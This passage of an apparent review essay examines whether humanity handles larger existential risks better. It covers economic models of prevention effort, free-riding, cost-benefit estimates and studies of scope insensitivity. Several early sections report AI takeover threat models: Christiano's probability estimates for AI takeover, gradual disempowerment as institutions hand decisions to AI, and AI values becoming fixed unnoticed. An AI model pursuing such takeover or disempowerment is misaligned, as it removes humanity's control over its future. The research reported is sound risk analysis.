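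Regimes have always fallen eventually, but Bostrom suggested that advanced surveillance or mind control could make a world government stable against any uprising. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction and irreversible collapse from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the future and every realistic means of regaining it. Disempowered people might still be alive and prosperous. This could happen without any disaster, if institutions handed one decision after another to AI systems until nobody could take them back.

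This matters for the claim that humanity handles higher-stakes problems better, because people may not notice what is at stake. Mass death is hard to miss, but a slow loss of control may never involve a decision that is obviously critical. Ord treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that smaller harms from AI could accumulate, weakening political institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock caused an irreversible collapse. So humanity might take more care when more lives are at risk, but little care over other ways it could lose its future.

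A tyranny is a conflict in Shah's sense because the dictator wants it, so it falls largely outside his claim. An AI takeover that no developer intended would be an accident.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published separate estimates for several of these outcomes in 2023 because people kept asking him for the chance of "a really bad outcome". He used "takeover" to mean a world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people, and "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

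| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, from any cause | 20% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

In about half of the takeovers he envisaged, most people survive, mainly because the AI systems might care about humans a little. The 46% includes all the takeovers, plus a 9% chance of extinction from other causes, such as more destructive wars, and a 15% chance of other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. A threshold based on deaths would therefore miss more than half of the 46%.

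He advised readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that an estimate of 50% might be 33% or 66% on another day. Even so, his figure varies by a factor of about four, from 11% to 46%, depending on which outcome the question describes. In a comment, he put the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over at 15% given the efforts he expected people to make to prevent it. He put it at about 50%, roughly three times as high, if nobody made any effort, although he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption.

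### Whose idea of a good future

Cremer and Kemp object that definitions based on lost potential depend on values most people may not share. They trace the best-known definitions to a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope of improving on human nature through technology, the view that more happy lives always make the world better, and the belief that the distant future matters overwhelmingly. Bostrom's classification would count a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without much technological progress as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt many people would accept this.

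Ord does not specify what humanity's "potential" is, and proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential before deciding what that potential is. They also think vague wording hides a writer's values, whereas Bostrom at least stated his openly. They want researchers to study the chances of mass death and extinction separately from the ethical question of what kind of future is worth having.

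Counting deaths is a value judgement too, because it gives every death the same weight and gives no weight to slavery or torture that leaves the victims alive. Bostrom observes that whether something is a risk depends on how one evaluates the outcome, and Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that risk analysis will always be partly value-laden. Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition would help much when people disagree about values. They might agree on which events were catastrophes but would still disagree about how bad those events were.

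The objection is strong against technological maturity, which is a contested ideal, but weaker against the general idea of a lost future, because almost nobody wants a permanent tyranny. The values behind a death count are much less controversial than those behind either idea. A utilitarian who cares mostly about future centuries can accept a death count, and so can someone who cares only about people now alive. They would disagree about how much worse it is to kill everyone than to kill 99%, but both would go to great lengths to prevent either outcome.

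Deaths are also observable. Within a few years of a disaster, statisticians can estimate how many people it killed, whereas no one can confirm that a loss of humanity's future is permanent until that future is over. Forecasters can therefore predict deaths by a given date and later find out whether they were right. Historians can use a death toll to check how a danger turned out, alongside what people knew and did about it at the time, but they have no confirmed case of a permanent loss to study.

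## Why larger stakes should call forth more effort

The main theoretical argument for the higher-stakes claim is about incentives. People will give up more money, time and other opportunities to prevent a loss when they have more to lose. A village that expects a flood to do $1 million of damage won't build a $50 million barrier, but a large port might. If people treat dangers of every size this way, the ones that could kill a significant fraction of humanity should get the most care. This reasoning is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to.

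### How much prevention is worth buying

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss L, measured in money, and has probability p₀ if nobody does anything about it. People can make an effort x, at a cost of c per unit. Each unit cuts the probability by the same proportion, so x units bring it down to p₀·exp(−kx), where k measures how well the effort works. The expected loss is this probability times L. Someone who bears the whole loss, and judges its size correctly, will choose x to minimise the expected loss plus the cost of the effort:

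p₀·exp(−kx)·L + cx

It makes sense to keep going until one more unit costs as much as it saves. A unit costs c and saves k times the current expected loss, so the effort stops when the remaining probability is

p = c/(kL)

This holds only if c/(kL) is below p₀. Otherwise even the first unit costs more than it saves, and the best choice is to do nothing.

If the stakes are ten times as large, the remaining probability is a tenth as large. The expected loss, p·L, is therefore always c/k, however large L is. (The quantity c/k is the price of cutting the probability to about 37% of what it was.)

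"Humanity handles higher-stakes problems better" could mean that people put more effort into them, that people are less likely to fail at them, or that such problems do less expected harm. In this model, larger stakes bring more effort and a lower probability of failure, but the expected harm stays the same. A rational, well-informed person who bears the entire loss would do no better, because lowering the probability further would take more effort than the reduction in expected harm is worth.

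Shah and Shlegeris were arguing about how likely AI is to end in disaster, so the relevant meaning of "better" in their dispute is a lower probability of failure. Someone choosing which dangers to work on also cares about expected harm, and can't dismiss large dangers just because people will already have taken more care over them.

The results also depend on how quickly the returns to effort diminish. If x units of effort instead reduce the probability to p₀/(1 + kx), it falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the stakes. Making the stakes ten times as large then cuts the probability to about a third, so the expected harm roughly triples. But if a fixed amount of effort could eliminate the danger, large enough stakes would justify that effort, and the expected harm would fall to zero. The claim that larger problems do less expected harm is therefore most plausible for problems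 that can be eliminated entirely.

### When many share the loss

Preventing a global catastrophe is a public good: it benefits everyone, whether or not they contributed. Suppose that n equal actors, such as countries, each bear L/n of the loss and decide separately how much effort to make. Each bears the full cost of its own effort but counts only its own share of the benefit. They therefore stop adding effort once the remaining probability of catastrophe falls to nc/(kL), again provided that this is below p₀.

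The table is based on an assumed p₀ of 10% and c/k of $100 billion. For scale, $100 trillion is a little less than the world now produces in a year.

| Loss if disaster strikes | Actors | Total spending | Remaining probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 1 | $230 billion | 1% | $100 billion |
| $100 trillion | 1 | $460 billion | 0.1% | $100 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | 1 | $690 billion | 0.01% | $100 billion |
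| $10 trillion | 100 | Nothing | 10% | $1 trillion |
| $100 trillion | 100 | Nothing | 10% | $10 trillion |
| $1,000 trillion | 100 | $230 billion | 1% | $10 trillion |

With 100 actors, nobody spends anything until the loss passes $100 trillion. Below that, larger stakes only add to the expected harm. Above it, the probability of the loss falls as the stakes rise, as it does for a single actor, but it stays 100 times as high as a single actor would accept.

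This gives optimists a reasonable reply to examples of neglected problems, since a world that ignores a $10 trillion problem may still act on a $1,000 trillion one. But humanity can still cope badly even if the higher-stakes claim is true in this sense. When the loss is $1,000 trillion, the 100 actors together spend only what one actor would spend on a problem a hundredth of the size, and another dollar of effort would save the group $100.

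Real countries don't all have the same amount to lose. If one has more to lose than any other, it will be willing to continue after the rest have stopped, and in this model it ends up making all the effort. A country that bears a quarter of the loss brings the probability down to 4c/(kL), regardless of how many small countries there are. Treaties can also help if they get countries to act more like a single actor.

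### Dangers that do not fit the model

The model holds c/k constant, but larger problems may be harder to solve. If c/k rises in proportion to the stakes, people do no better on large problems than on small ones. In the table's example, a single actor facing a loss of $100 trillion would still leave a 1% chance of disaster if c/k were $1 trillion. If difficulty rises faster than the stakes, larger problems turn out worse even though people try harder. This could easily happen with dangers that cross borders, because more governments have to cooperate and any one of them may be able to ruin the result.

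The loss to the person deciding may also stop growing as a disaster gets larger. An ordinary person's chance of dying rises with the share of humanity killed, so self-interest gives some reason to care whether a disaster kills 1% or 50% of people, but almost no reason to care whether it kills 99% or 100%, as in Parfit's two wars. A leader whose capital would be among the first targets in a nuclear war may personally lose as much from a small exchange as from a large one.

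For a company, the limit can be much lower, because it can't lose more than it is worth. If a company is worth $1 trillion, that is the largest loss it can include in its financial calculations, even if its product could kill billions. With the numbers above, it would spend nothing on prevention. Its managers presumably care about their own lives and other people's, but they have to weigh that concern against the financial incentive.

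Finally, the model takes the danger as given, whereas people often create dangers because they expect to gain from them. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, describes companies and states as capturing much of the benefit of new technologies while bearing only a fraction of the risk. Shah's restriction to accidents doesn't remove this problem, because somebody may still want the profitable activity that makes an accident possible.

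Even people who bear the whole risk may accept a lot of it. In slides from November 2025, the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends heavily on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, people should accept a 33% chance of extinction. If it is 2 or 3, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, because people who already live well gain more from extra years than from extra goods.

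But if the AI would also halve death rates by curing diseases, even people with a γ of 3 should accept a risk of about 25%. To someone who cares only about personal survival, death from AI is no worse than death from cancer. People who fully understand the stakes and act entirely in their own interests could therefore still run a risk that would appal anyone who cares about humanity's survival.

### Growth and the demand for safety

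Some economists expect people to spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have better lives to lose. In the effort model, c falls and L rises, so the remaining probability should fall. This argument is about richer societies, but larger dangers create the same incentive.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) develop the argument mathematically. They assume the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is proportional to A^α·x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. People give up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning risky technologies. New technology raises the risk if people give up nothing, but it also makes them rich enough to give up some consumption.

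At first, the best policy is to sacrifice nothing for safety, so the risk rises as technology advances. Past a certain level of wealth, safety becomes worth buying and the risk starts to fall. The paper calls this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. It would explain why humanity might now be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for proper protection.

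In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. At exactly 1, the risk keeps falling, but so slowly that a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. In the authors' example, γ is 1.5 and the risk is now about 0.1% a year and begins to fall in roughly 25 years. Even a society that always chose the best policy by its own standards would have only about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The best policy today in this example is to spend nothing on safety, which the authors acknowledge is an unappealing feature of the simple version. They can get some early spending by changing the assumption about how well the first safety measures work.

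The philosopher David Thorstad had criticised Aschenbrenner's earlier 2020 version, which made risk depend on how much people consume. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) points out that the people most worried about extinction mainly fear AI and engineered diseases, which become more dangerous as technology advances. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could steer one towards it.

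Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model survives this criticism, and making risk depend directly on technology does answer part of it. But they still have to assume that β is greater than α, which means that a society can always reduce the risk by holding its consumption steady and putting all the gains from new technology into safety. The assumption fails if some inventions create dangers that no amount of money can contain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that catastrophe would then be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero.

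Thorstad's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the model assumes society chooses the best policy, whereas safety is a global public good that each country would prefer others to provide. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusions, and call for more research on how policy goes wrong. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also note that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. They add that an AI's values might become fixed before anyone realises that growth is making extinction more likely.

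The effect of wealth may also be weaker for companies that make risky technology. A consumer gets less from each extra television, but a company has no similar reason to care less about each extra dollar of revenue. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models how much computing power should go to safety research, gives each unit of AI services the same weight however many there are. Growth in this model therefore doesn't make extra services less valuable compared with safety.

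*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of spending that goes to health and the sharp growth in alternative energy research as evidence that richer societies turn towards safety. The energy research is more relevant because a stable climate is a public good, whereas health spending mostly shows that people will pay to protect themselves and their families.

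Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a ten-thousandth of one per cent of world output. They think this figure greatly understates the real effort, because it leaves out measures that governments take mainly to prevent smaller disasters and what people give up because of regulation. They also observe that the share was zero 300 years ago, when hardly anyone had thought of humanity destroying itself. The share has grown since then, but very little given how much the danger has increased.

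### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify

Governments put a price on reducing the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million per life saved, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they get a risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. That gives an American about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

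They propose a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. The benefit therefore exceeds the cost even if the United States counts only American lives. Four-fifths of the benefit, about $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive.

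These figures are deliberately cautious. The authors think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect, and with less conservative values for lives and discounting, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. However, they don't derive either estimate of the effect from data. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.06 percentage points, a thirtieth of the total.

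Their argument about pandemics is firmer because it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost. The Biden administration requested $88.2 billion over five years for this kind of work in its 2023 budget, but Congress did not approve it.

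If Shulman and Thornley are right, the United States handles larger problems worse in one important respect. Their package would save a life for about $2.2 million on average, or $4.3 million after discounting, well below what the government is willing to pay to save a life through safer roads. In the effort model, a sensible government would keep spending on each danger until the last life saved cost the same everywhere. A government that passes up cheaper ways to save lives by preventing catastrophes is making less effort for each expected death, even if it spends a lot in total.

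The same figures also suggest that the model's c/k of $100 billion was far too low. If $400 billion reduces a 1.85% risk by only 0.1 percentage points, then c/k is about $7 trillion. If further spending worked equally well, the United States acting alone in its own interest would stop spending when the risk was still about 1.1% per decade. So even if the incentive argument is correct, a substantial chance of disaster could remain.

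### Optimal spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones compares AI with Covid. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP (the value of everything their economy produces in a year), mostly by working and shopping less, to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP.

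The response to Covid shows how much people will give up when they fear for their lives, but much of what they did also protected them personally. Someone who stays at home is less likely to catch a virus, whatever the neighbours do. Nobody can protect themselves individually from an AI that kills everyone, so people are much more tempted to leave the sacrifices to others.

Jones then uses a model with the same exponential form as the one above, except that some of the risk remains however much people spend. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, and prevention can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model counts only the interests of people now alive. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also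 ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. At $10 million per life, cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000. The calculation appears to measure spending in decades of income but the value of life in years of income, which makes prevention look about ten times as valuable as it should. If both were measured in the same units, the best spending in the main case would be zero, and the risk would have to be around 3% before any spending was worthwhile. But Jones also cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%,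 depending on the question. At 5%, the corrected calculation still supports spending several per cent of GDP a year.

Some of the risk in Jones's model cannot be removed. Adding the interests of one future generation triples the value at stake. Optimal spending nearly doubles, to 29.5% of GDP, but the remaining risk falls only from 0.67% to 0.56%, so expected harm is about two and a half times as large as before. The error in units affects these amounts, but whenever part of a risk cannot be removed, high enough stakes will increase expected harm despite the extra spending.

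One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, nearly 3,000 times Ord's estimate of what the world spent on all existential risks in 2020. Spending on AI safety has grown since then, but it would need to have grown enormously to come close. The US National Science Foundation's AI safety grant programme, which Shulman and Thornley call a promising step, was worth $20 million. Growiec and Prettner, who use a different model, also conclude that the world invests too little in AI safety.

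The economists disagree widely about how much spending is best, mainly because they make different guesses about what money can achieve. Shulman and Thornley assume that each dollar removes a share of the risk about ten times as large as in Jones's main case. Nobody has measured how much AI risk a dollar removes, and the amount could change quickly as researchers learn which safety methods work.

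If the United States would gain from prevention even if it paid the whole cost itself, free-riding between countries can't fully explain low spending, and some of the failure must occur within countries. The Australian Treasury lecture suggests several causes, including uncertainty about the size of the risk and future generations' lack of a vote. An individual voter also gains almost nothing from studying a remote danger, since one vote is very unlikely to change national policy. Politicians therefore face little pressure to act before a crisis, and those who prevent a disaster will struggle to prove that they did.

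## Whether people notice how large the stakes are

The incentive argument assumes that people judge the size of a possible loss correctly. If a danger that could kill a billion people feels much like one that could kill a million, people have no reason to work harder to prevent it. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested how closely people's concern matches the size of a harm, starting with studies of polluted lakes and dying birds.

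### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

*Scope insensitivity* is the tendency to put about the same value on preventing a harm regardless of how many it affects. The standard example is a survey that William Desvousges and colleagues published in 1993. They told shoppers at two American malls that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that nets over the ponds would keep the birds out. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The three groups were willing to pay an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively, so saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average by 10%.

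If people responded to catastrophes in this way, the incentive argument would fail. In the effort model, a danger a hundred times as large would get only enough extra effort to cut its remaining probability by about 9%, so its expected harm would be about 91 times as large.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had similarly reported in 1986 that people in Ontario would pay little more to clean up all the province's lakes than those in one small part of it. He and his colleagues later suggested that, when asked to pay to save birds, people picture a single bird with oil-soaked feathers and choose an amount based on how that image makes them feel, so the number of birds hardly affects their answer.

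Economists argued fiercely about the bird survey, partly because a lot of money was at stake. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, governments wanted to use such surveys to work out how much Exxon owed for damage to nature. Exxon paid for the bird study, which suggested that such surveys were worthless. Critics pointed out that the questionnaire also described the birds as a share of their population: "much less than 1%" for the smallest number, "less than 1%" for the next and "about 2%" for the largest. A respondent who focused on the percentages could reasonably have thought all three problems were small.

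Two prominent critics of these surveys had said there were few tests with separate groups besides those by Exxon's researchers and Kahneman. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson, who had worked on Alaska's own survey of the spill, listed more than 30. In most of them, people would pay more for a larger quantity. The bird result is therefore an extreme case, and better surveys reduce the problem. But the amounts usually rise much less than the quantity does, and the incentive argument works best if they rise in proportion. Some of the shortfall is sensible, since few households could pay $8,000 for nets. The last bird saved may also matter less than the first, though it is harder to argue this about the billionth human death.

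### Extinction and near-extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction that most people would see a greater difference between peace and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked the outcomes, and those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst were then asked which difference was greater "in terms of badness".

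Only 23% of the British participants who gave that ranking thought the second difference was greater, as Parfit did. Other groups read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. A third group read the original wording but was asked to remember the long-term consequences. They were told that humanity could recover from a disaster with survivors and have a long future, but would have no future if it went extinct. The last group was told that if humanity survived, its future would be free of war, crime and depression.

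| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages are the shares of people who gave Parfit's answer. The two public samples had 1,251 and 855 people, divided among the five versions. The last column is much less certain because only 28 people in that group answered the original question. All the increases in the public samples were statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the United States.

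Schubert and his co-authors conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The reminder roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit in both countries, which supports this conclusion. However, it mentioned the consideration that favours his answer, so some participants may have guessed which answer was expected. About 60% of the Americans still disagreed with him after reading it.

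Unlike the shoppers, these participants were not ignoring numbers. Going from no catastrophe to one that kills 80% of people adds four times as many deaths as going from there to extinction, so anyone who measures stakes in deaths should give the majority's answer. The results suggest that most people would not take much more care to prevent extinction than to prevent a catastrophe that kills 80% of people. Both are far above the threshold Shah had in mind, and the experiment didn't test whether people would take more care to prevent either one than to prevent a plane crash.

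### A priority, but sixth out of eight

More recent surveys by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. When another sample ranked eight issues, extinction risk came sixth on average, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes.

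This is not because people consider extinction very unlikely. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, close to the 6% that experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament, and the median Chinese participant said 15%. But the median American said the chance would have to be 30% for extinction to become the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. The estimates of extinction risk are shaky, since the public's answers to such questions can change enormously with the wording.

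The ranking is easier to defend if only deaths among people now alive count. A 5% chance of killing 8.2 billion people within a century amounts to about 4 million expected deaths a year, more than the 1.2 million on the roads but far fewer than from disease. People may also think that governments already spend heavily on reducing extinction risks. The median American guessed that 2% of the world's income goes towards this, about 20,000 times Ord's admittedly narrow estimate.

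Coleman and colleagues then tried to make the scale of extinction more vivid. Half of 1,000 Americans first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. The comparison lowered the median probability they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But their choices between spending on extinction risks and spending on other problems were almost the same as the other participants'. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change people's priorities either. These results suggest that explaining the stakes won't be enough, although a short online exercise is a weak test of what years of public debate might do.

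### Dividing money among several dangers

People also have to decide which dangers to work on. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, 2025) asked Americans to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to divide among three independent risks. For each risk, participants saw the probability of disaster and how much spending the entire budget on that risk would reduce it. They had to minimise the chance that at least one of the three disasters would happen.

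Humanity survives only if it survives every risk, so the chances of survival have to be multiplied:

S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

Here sᵢ is the chance of surviving risk i if nobody spends anything on it, aᵢ is how much the full budget would add to that chance, and vᵢ is the share of the budget spent on risk i. A little more money for one risk raises S by a proportion that depends on aᵢ divided by the current chance of surviving that risk. The best strategy is to spend first on the risk with the lowest ratio of current survival chance to aᵢ. Once spending has raised that ratio to the next lowest, both risks should get money in amounts that keep their ratios equal.

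Suppose the chances of surviving three risks are 30%, 40% and 80%, and spending the full budget on any one of them would add 50, 50 and 10 percentage points respectively. Dividing each chance by its possible gain gives ratios of 0.6, 0.8 and 8. The best plan gives $60 million to the first risk, $40 million to the second and nothing to the third, which raises the overall chance of survival from 9.6% to 28.8%. An even split would raise it to only 22%.

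Participants in the experiment spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness with entropy, which is 0 if one risk gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get the same. The best allocations averaged 0.83 over 120 problems, and the participants' averaged 1.03. To see what people were responding to, the researchers fitted a simple formula with one weight for the chance of survival and another for how much money would help. Participants gave how much money would help about four-fifths of the weight that best matched the ideal allocations, but they gave the chance of survival only about a quarter. So they noticed which dangers money could reduce but paid too little attention to which were most likely to kill everyone.

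Rewording the problem didn't help. Elga and colleagues described the risks to one new group as chances of survival, and told another group by what factor the full budget would multiply each chance. Neither group's choices were closer to the best ones, even though the analysis left out everyone who failed a comprehension check, including 59% of the second group.

The mistake would probably do much less harm in reality. The experiment used survival chances as low as 1%, while Ord puts the chance of surviving the coming century's risk from AI at about 90% and from engineered pandemics at about 97%. Dividing by 0.90 or by 0.97 makes little difference, so with risks like these the best rule is close to spending where a dollar reduces the probability most. Participants handled that factor fairly well. All three disasters in each problem were also equally bad, so the experiment can't show how people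 respond to different stakes, only how they respond to different probabilities of extinction.

### Paying people to think harder

Survey participants lose nothing by giving a careless answer, and many economists expect them to do better when a mistake would cost them a lot. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* by asking 1,236 university students in Nairobi questions that people often get wrong. A correct answer could earn some students $1.30 and others $130, more than a typical participant's monthly income.

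One question was about breast cancer screening. About 1% of the women screened have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it wrongly gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Participants had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. The correct answer is about 7.8%, because most positive results come from healthy women, who are far more common. Only about one in nine answers to questions of this type came within five percentage points of the correct one, and the larger reward didn't increase that share.

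Students offered $130 spent about 40% longer on the questions, so they were trying harder. They did significantly better at only one of the six types of task, a pair of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, where the share of correct answers rose from 38% to 48%. Even with the large reward, error rates ranged from about 40% to 90%. The researchers had asked 68 people, mostly experimental economists, how much performance would improve when the reward rose from small to very large. Their average prediction was 25%, far more than the actual improvement.

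The students seem to have lacked the right way of looking at the problem, and trying harder rarely helped them find it. As the effort model predicts, higher stakes increased their effort, but the extra effort achieved very little. They also had to work alone and answer within an hour or so, whereas a government worried about a pandemic can spend years on the problem and hire someone who already knows how to interpret a screening test.

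Very large rewards can make people perform worse. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2005), Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues had 87 residents of a rural town in India play six games of memory, creativity and motor skill. The top prize for each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, and 400 rupees was close to what an average person in rural India spent in a month. Players with the small and medium prizes won 35% and 37% of the money available to them, while those with the largest prize won only 20%. At MIT, 24 students got fewer sums right when the pay was ten times as high, but they did better at pressing two keys alternately, which needed only physical effort.

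Later work suggests that this problem is avoidable. Macera (2025), in *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses*, gave the same adding task to 293 students in Chile. Among students who signed up without knowing what the task was, higher pay reduced the number of correct answers by 6%, which could easily have been chance. Higher pay increased correct answers by 12% among students who had volunteered for a study of mathematical skill, and by 9% among those who could practise first. The people who handle dangerous technology are usually both selected and trained, so Macera's results are probably a better guide to their behaviour than the games in India. But they can practise only the routine parts of the job, and nobody has experience of preventing human extinction.

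In all these experiments, the person who answered the question got the whole reward, whereas a legislator who correctly judges a risk to humanity gets almost none of the benefit.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, thinks the most extreme risks are especially likely to be neglected. In a "tragedy of the commons", people overuse something they share, such as a fishery, because each gains from taking more while everyone bears the damage. Societies can learn from experience to prevent this. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) describes a different problem, in which people misjudge and mismanage catastrophes too rare for anyone to learn from.

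Wiener gives three main reasons. The first builds on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on AI risk, illustrates it by asking whether more English words start with R or have R as their third letter. Most people say more start with R, because those words are easier to think of, but words with R as their third letter are more common. People have no memories of a disaster that has never happened, so they think it is less likely than it is. Wiener calls this the *unavailability* heuristic.

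*Mass numbing* is the weakening of people's emotional response as the number of victims grows. Someone may give generously to save one named child but feel almost nothing when they read that a famine threatens a million people. *Underdeterrence* is the failure of legal penalties to keep pace with the size of the harm. The threat of lawsuits and prosecution makes companies careful, but the penalty stops growing once it would bankrupt them, and after an extinction there would be no courts to impose one.

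Each of these gets worse as the possible harm increases, so Wiener's argument is close to the opposite of the higher-stakes claim. But numbing and underdeterrence depend on the size of a disaster, while unavailability depends on how rare it is. According to a presentation published by the OECD, a crisis often spurs governments to regulate a risk, but a catastrophe that happens only once gives them no earlier crisis to react to. This would not apply to a danger that causes smaller disasters first. People can also imagine some unprecedented events vividly, as decades of films about nuclear war have shown.

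The surveys by Coleman and colleagues fit only part of the argument, because they are more consistent with numbing than with unavailability. Ordinary people gave extinction about as high a probability as experts did, so they don't seem to dismiss it as too remote to happen. But they didn't think it mattered enough to come before schools and hospitals.

### Experts and institutions

The public's intuitions may matter less than these experiments suggest, because specialists make many of the important decisions. Wiener thinks experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, though usually less about vivid dangers such as terrorism. In the study of extinction and near-extinction, 86% of the people who worked on or cared most about existential risk gave Parfit's answer without prompting. But the researchers recruited these people because they cared about existential risk, so they may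 not resemble the officials who approve budgets.

Institutions also have methods that don't depend on how large a number feels. An official who puts the same price on every life saved counts a thousand deaths as a thousand times as bad as one. This is probably the best answer to the scope insensitivity in the bird survey, since the arithmetic removes it. But it works only if someone has estimated the probability of the disaster and has the authority to act on the result.

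Even then, governments don't always follow experts' priorities. When the US Environmental Protection Agency compared its specialists' views with the public's in the 1980s, the public's greatest worries included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites. The specialists rated none of these as a high risk to health. They also found that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to their own assessments. Elected politicians, who answer to voters, also control the funding.

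When a precaution is cheap and inconveniences nobody, specialists may be freer to act if the public is indifferent. But a precaution that costs several per cent of GDP, or stops a profitable industry from growing, needs voters to accept it. The largest dangers are more likely to require such precautions, so the public's view of the stakes probably matters most for the problems that the higher-stakes claim is about.

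## Whether groups cooperate more when more can be lost

People who judge a danger correctly still have to get others to help prevent it. In the effort model, each country leaves much of the work to the rest. Some dangers instead have a tipping point, which changes what each party gains by doing less. Little happens until people cross that point, and then everyone loses at once.

### The collective-risk game

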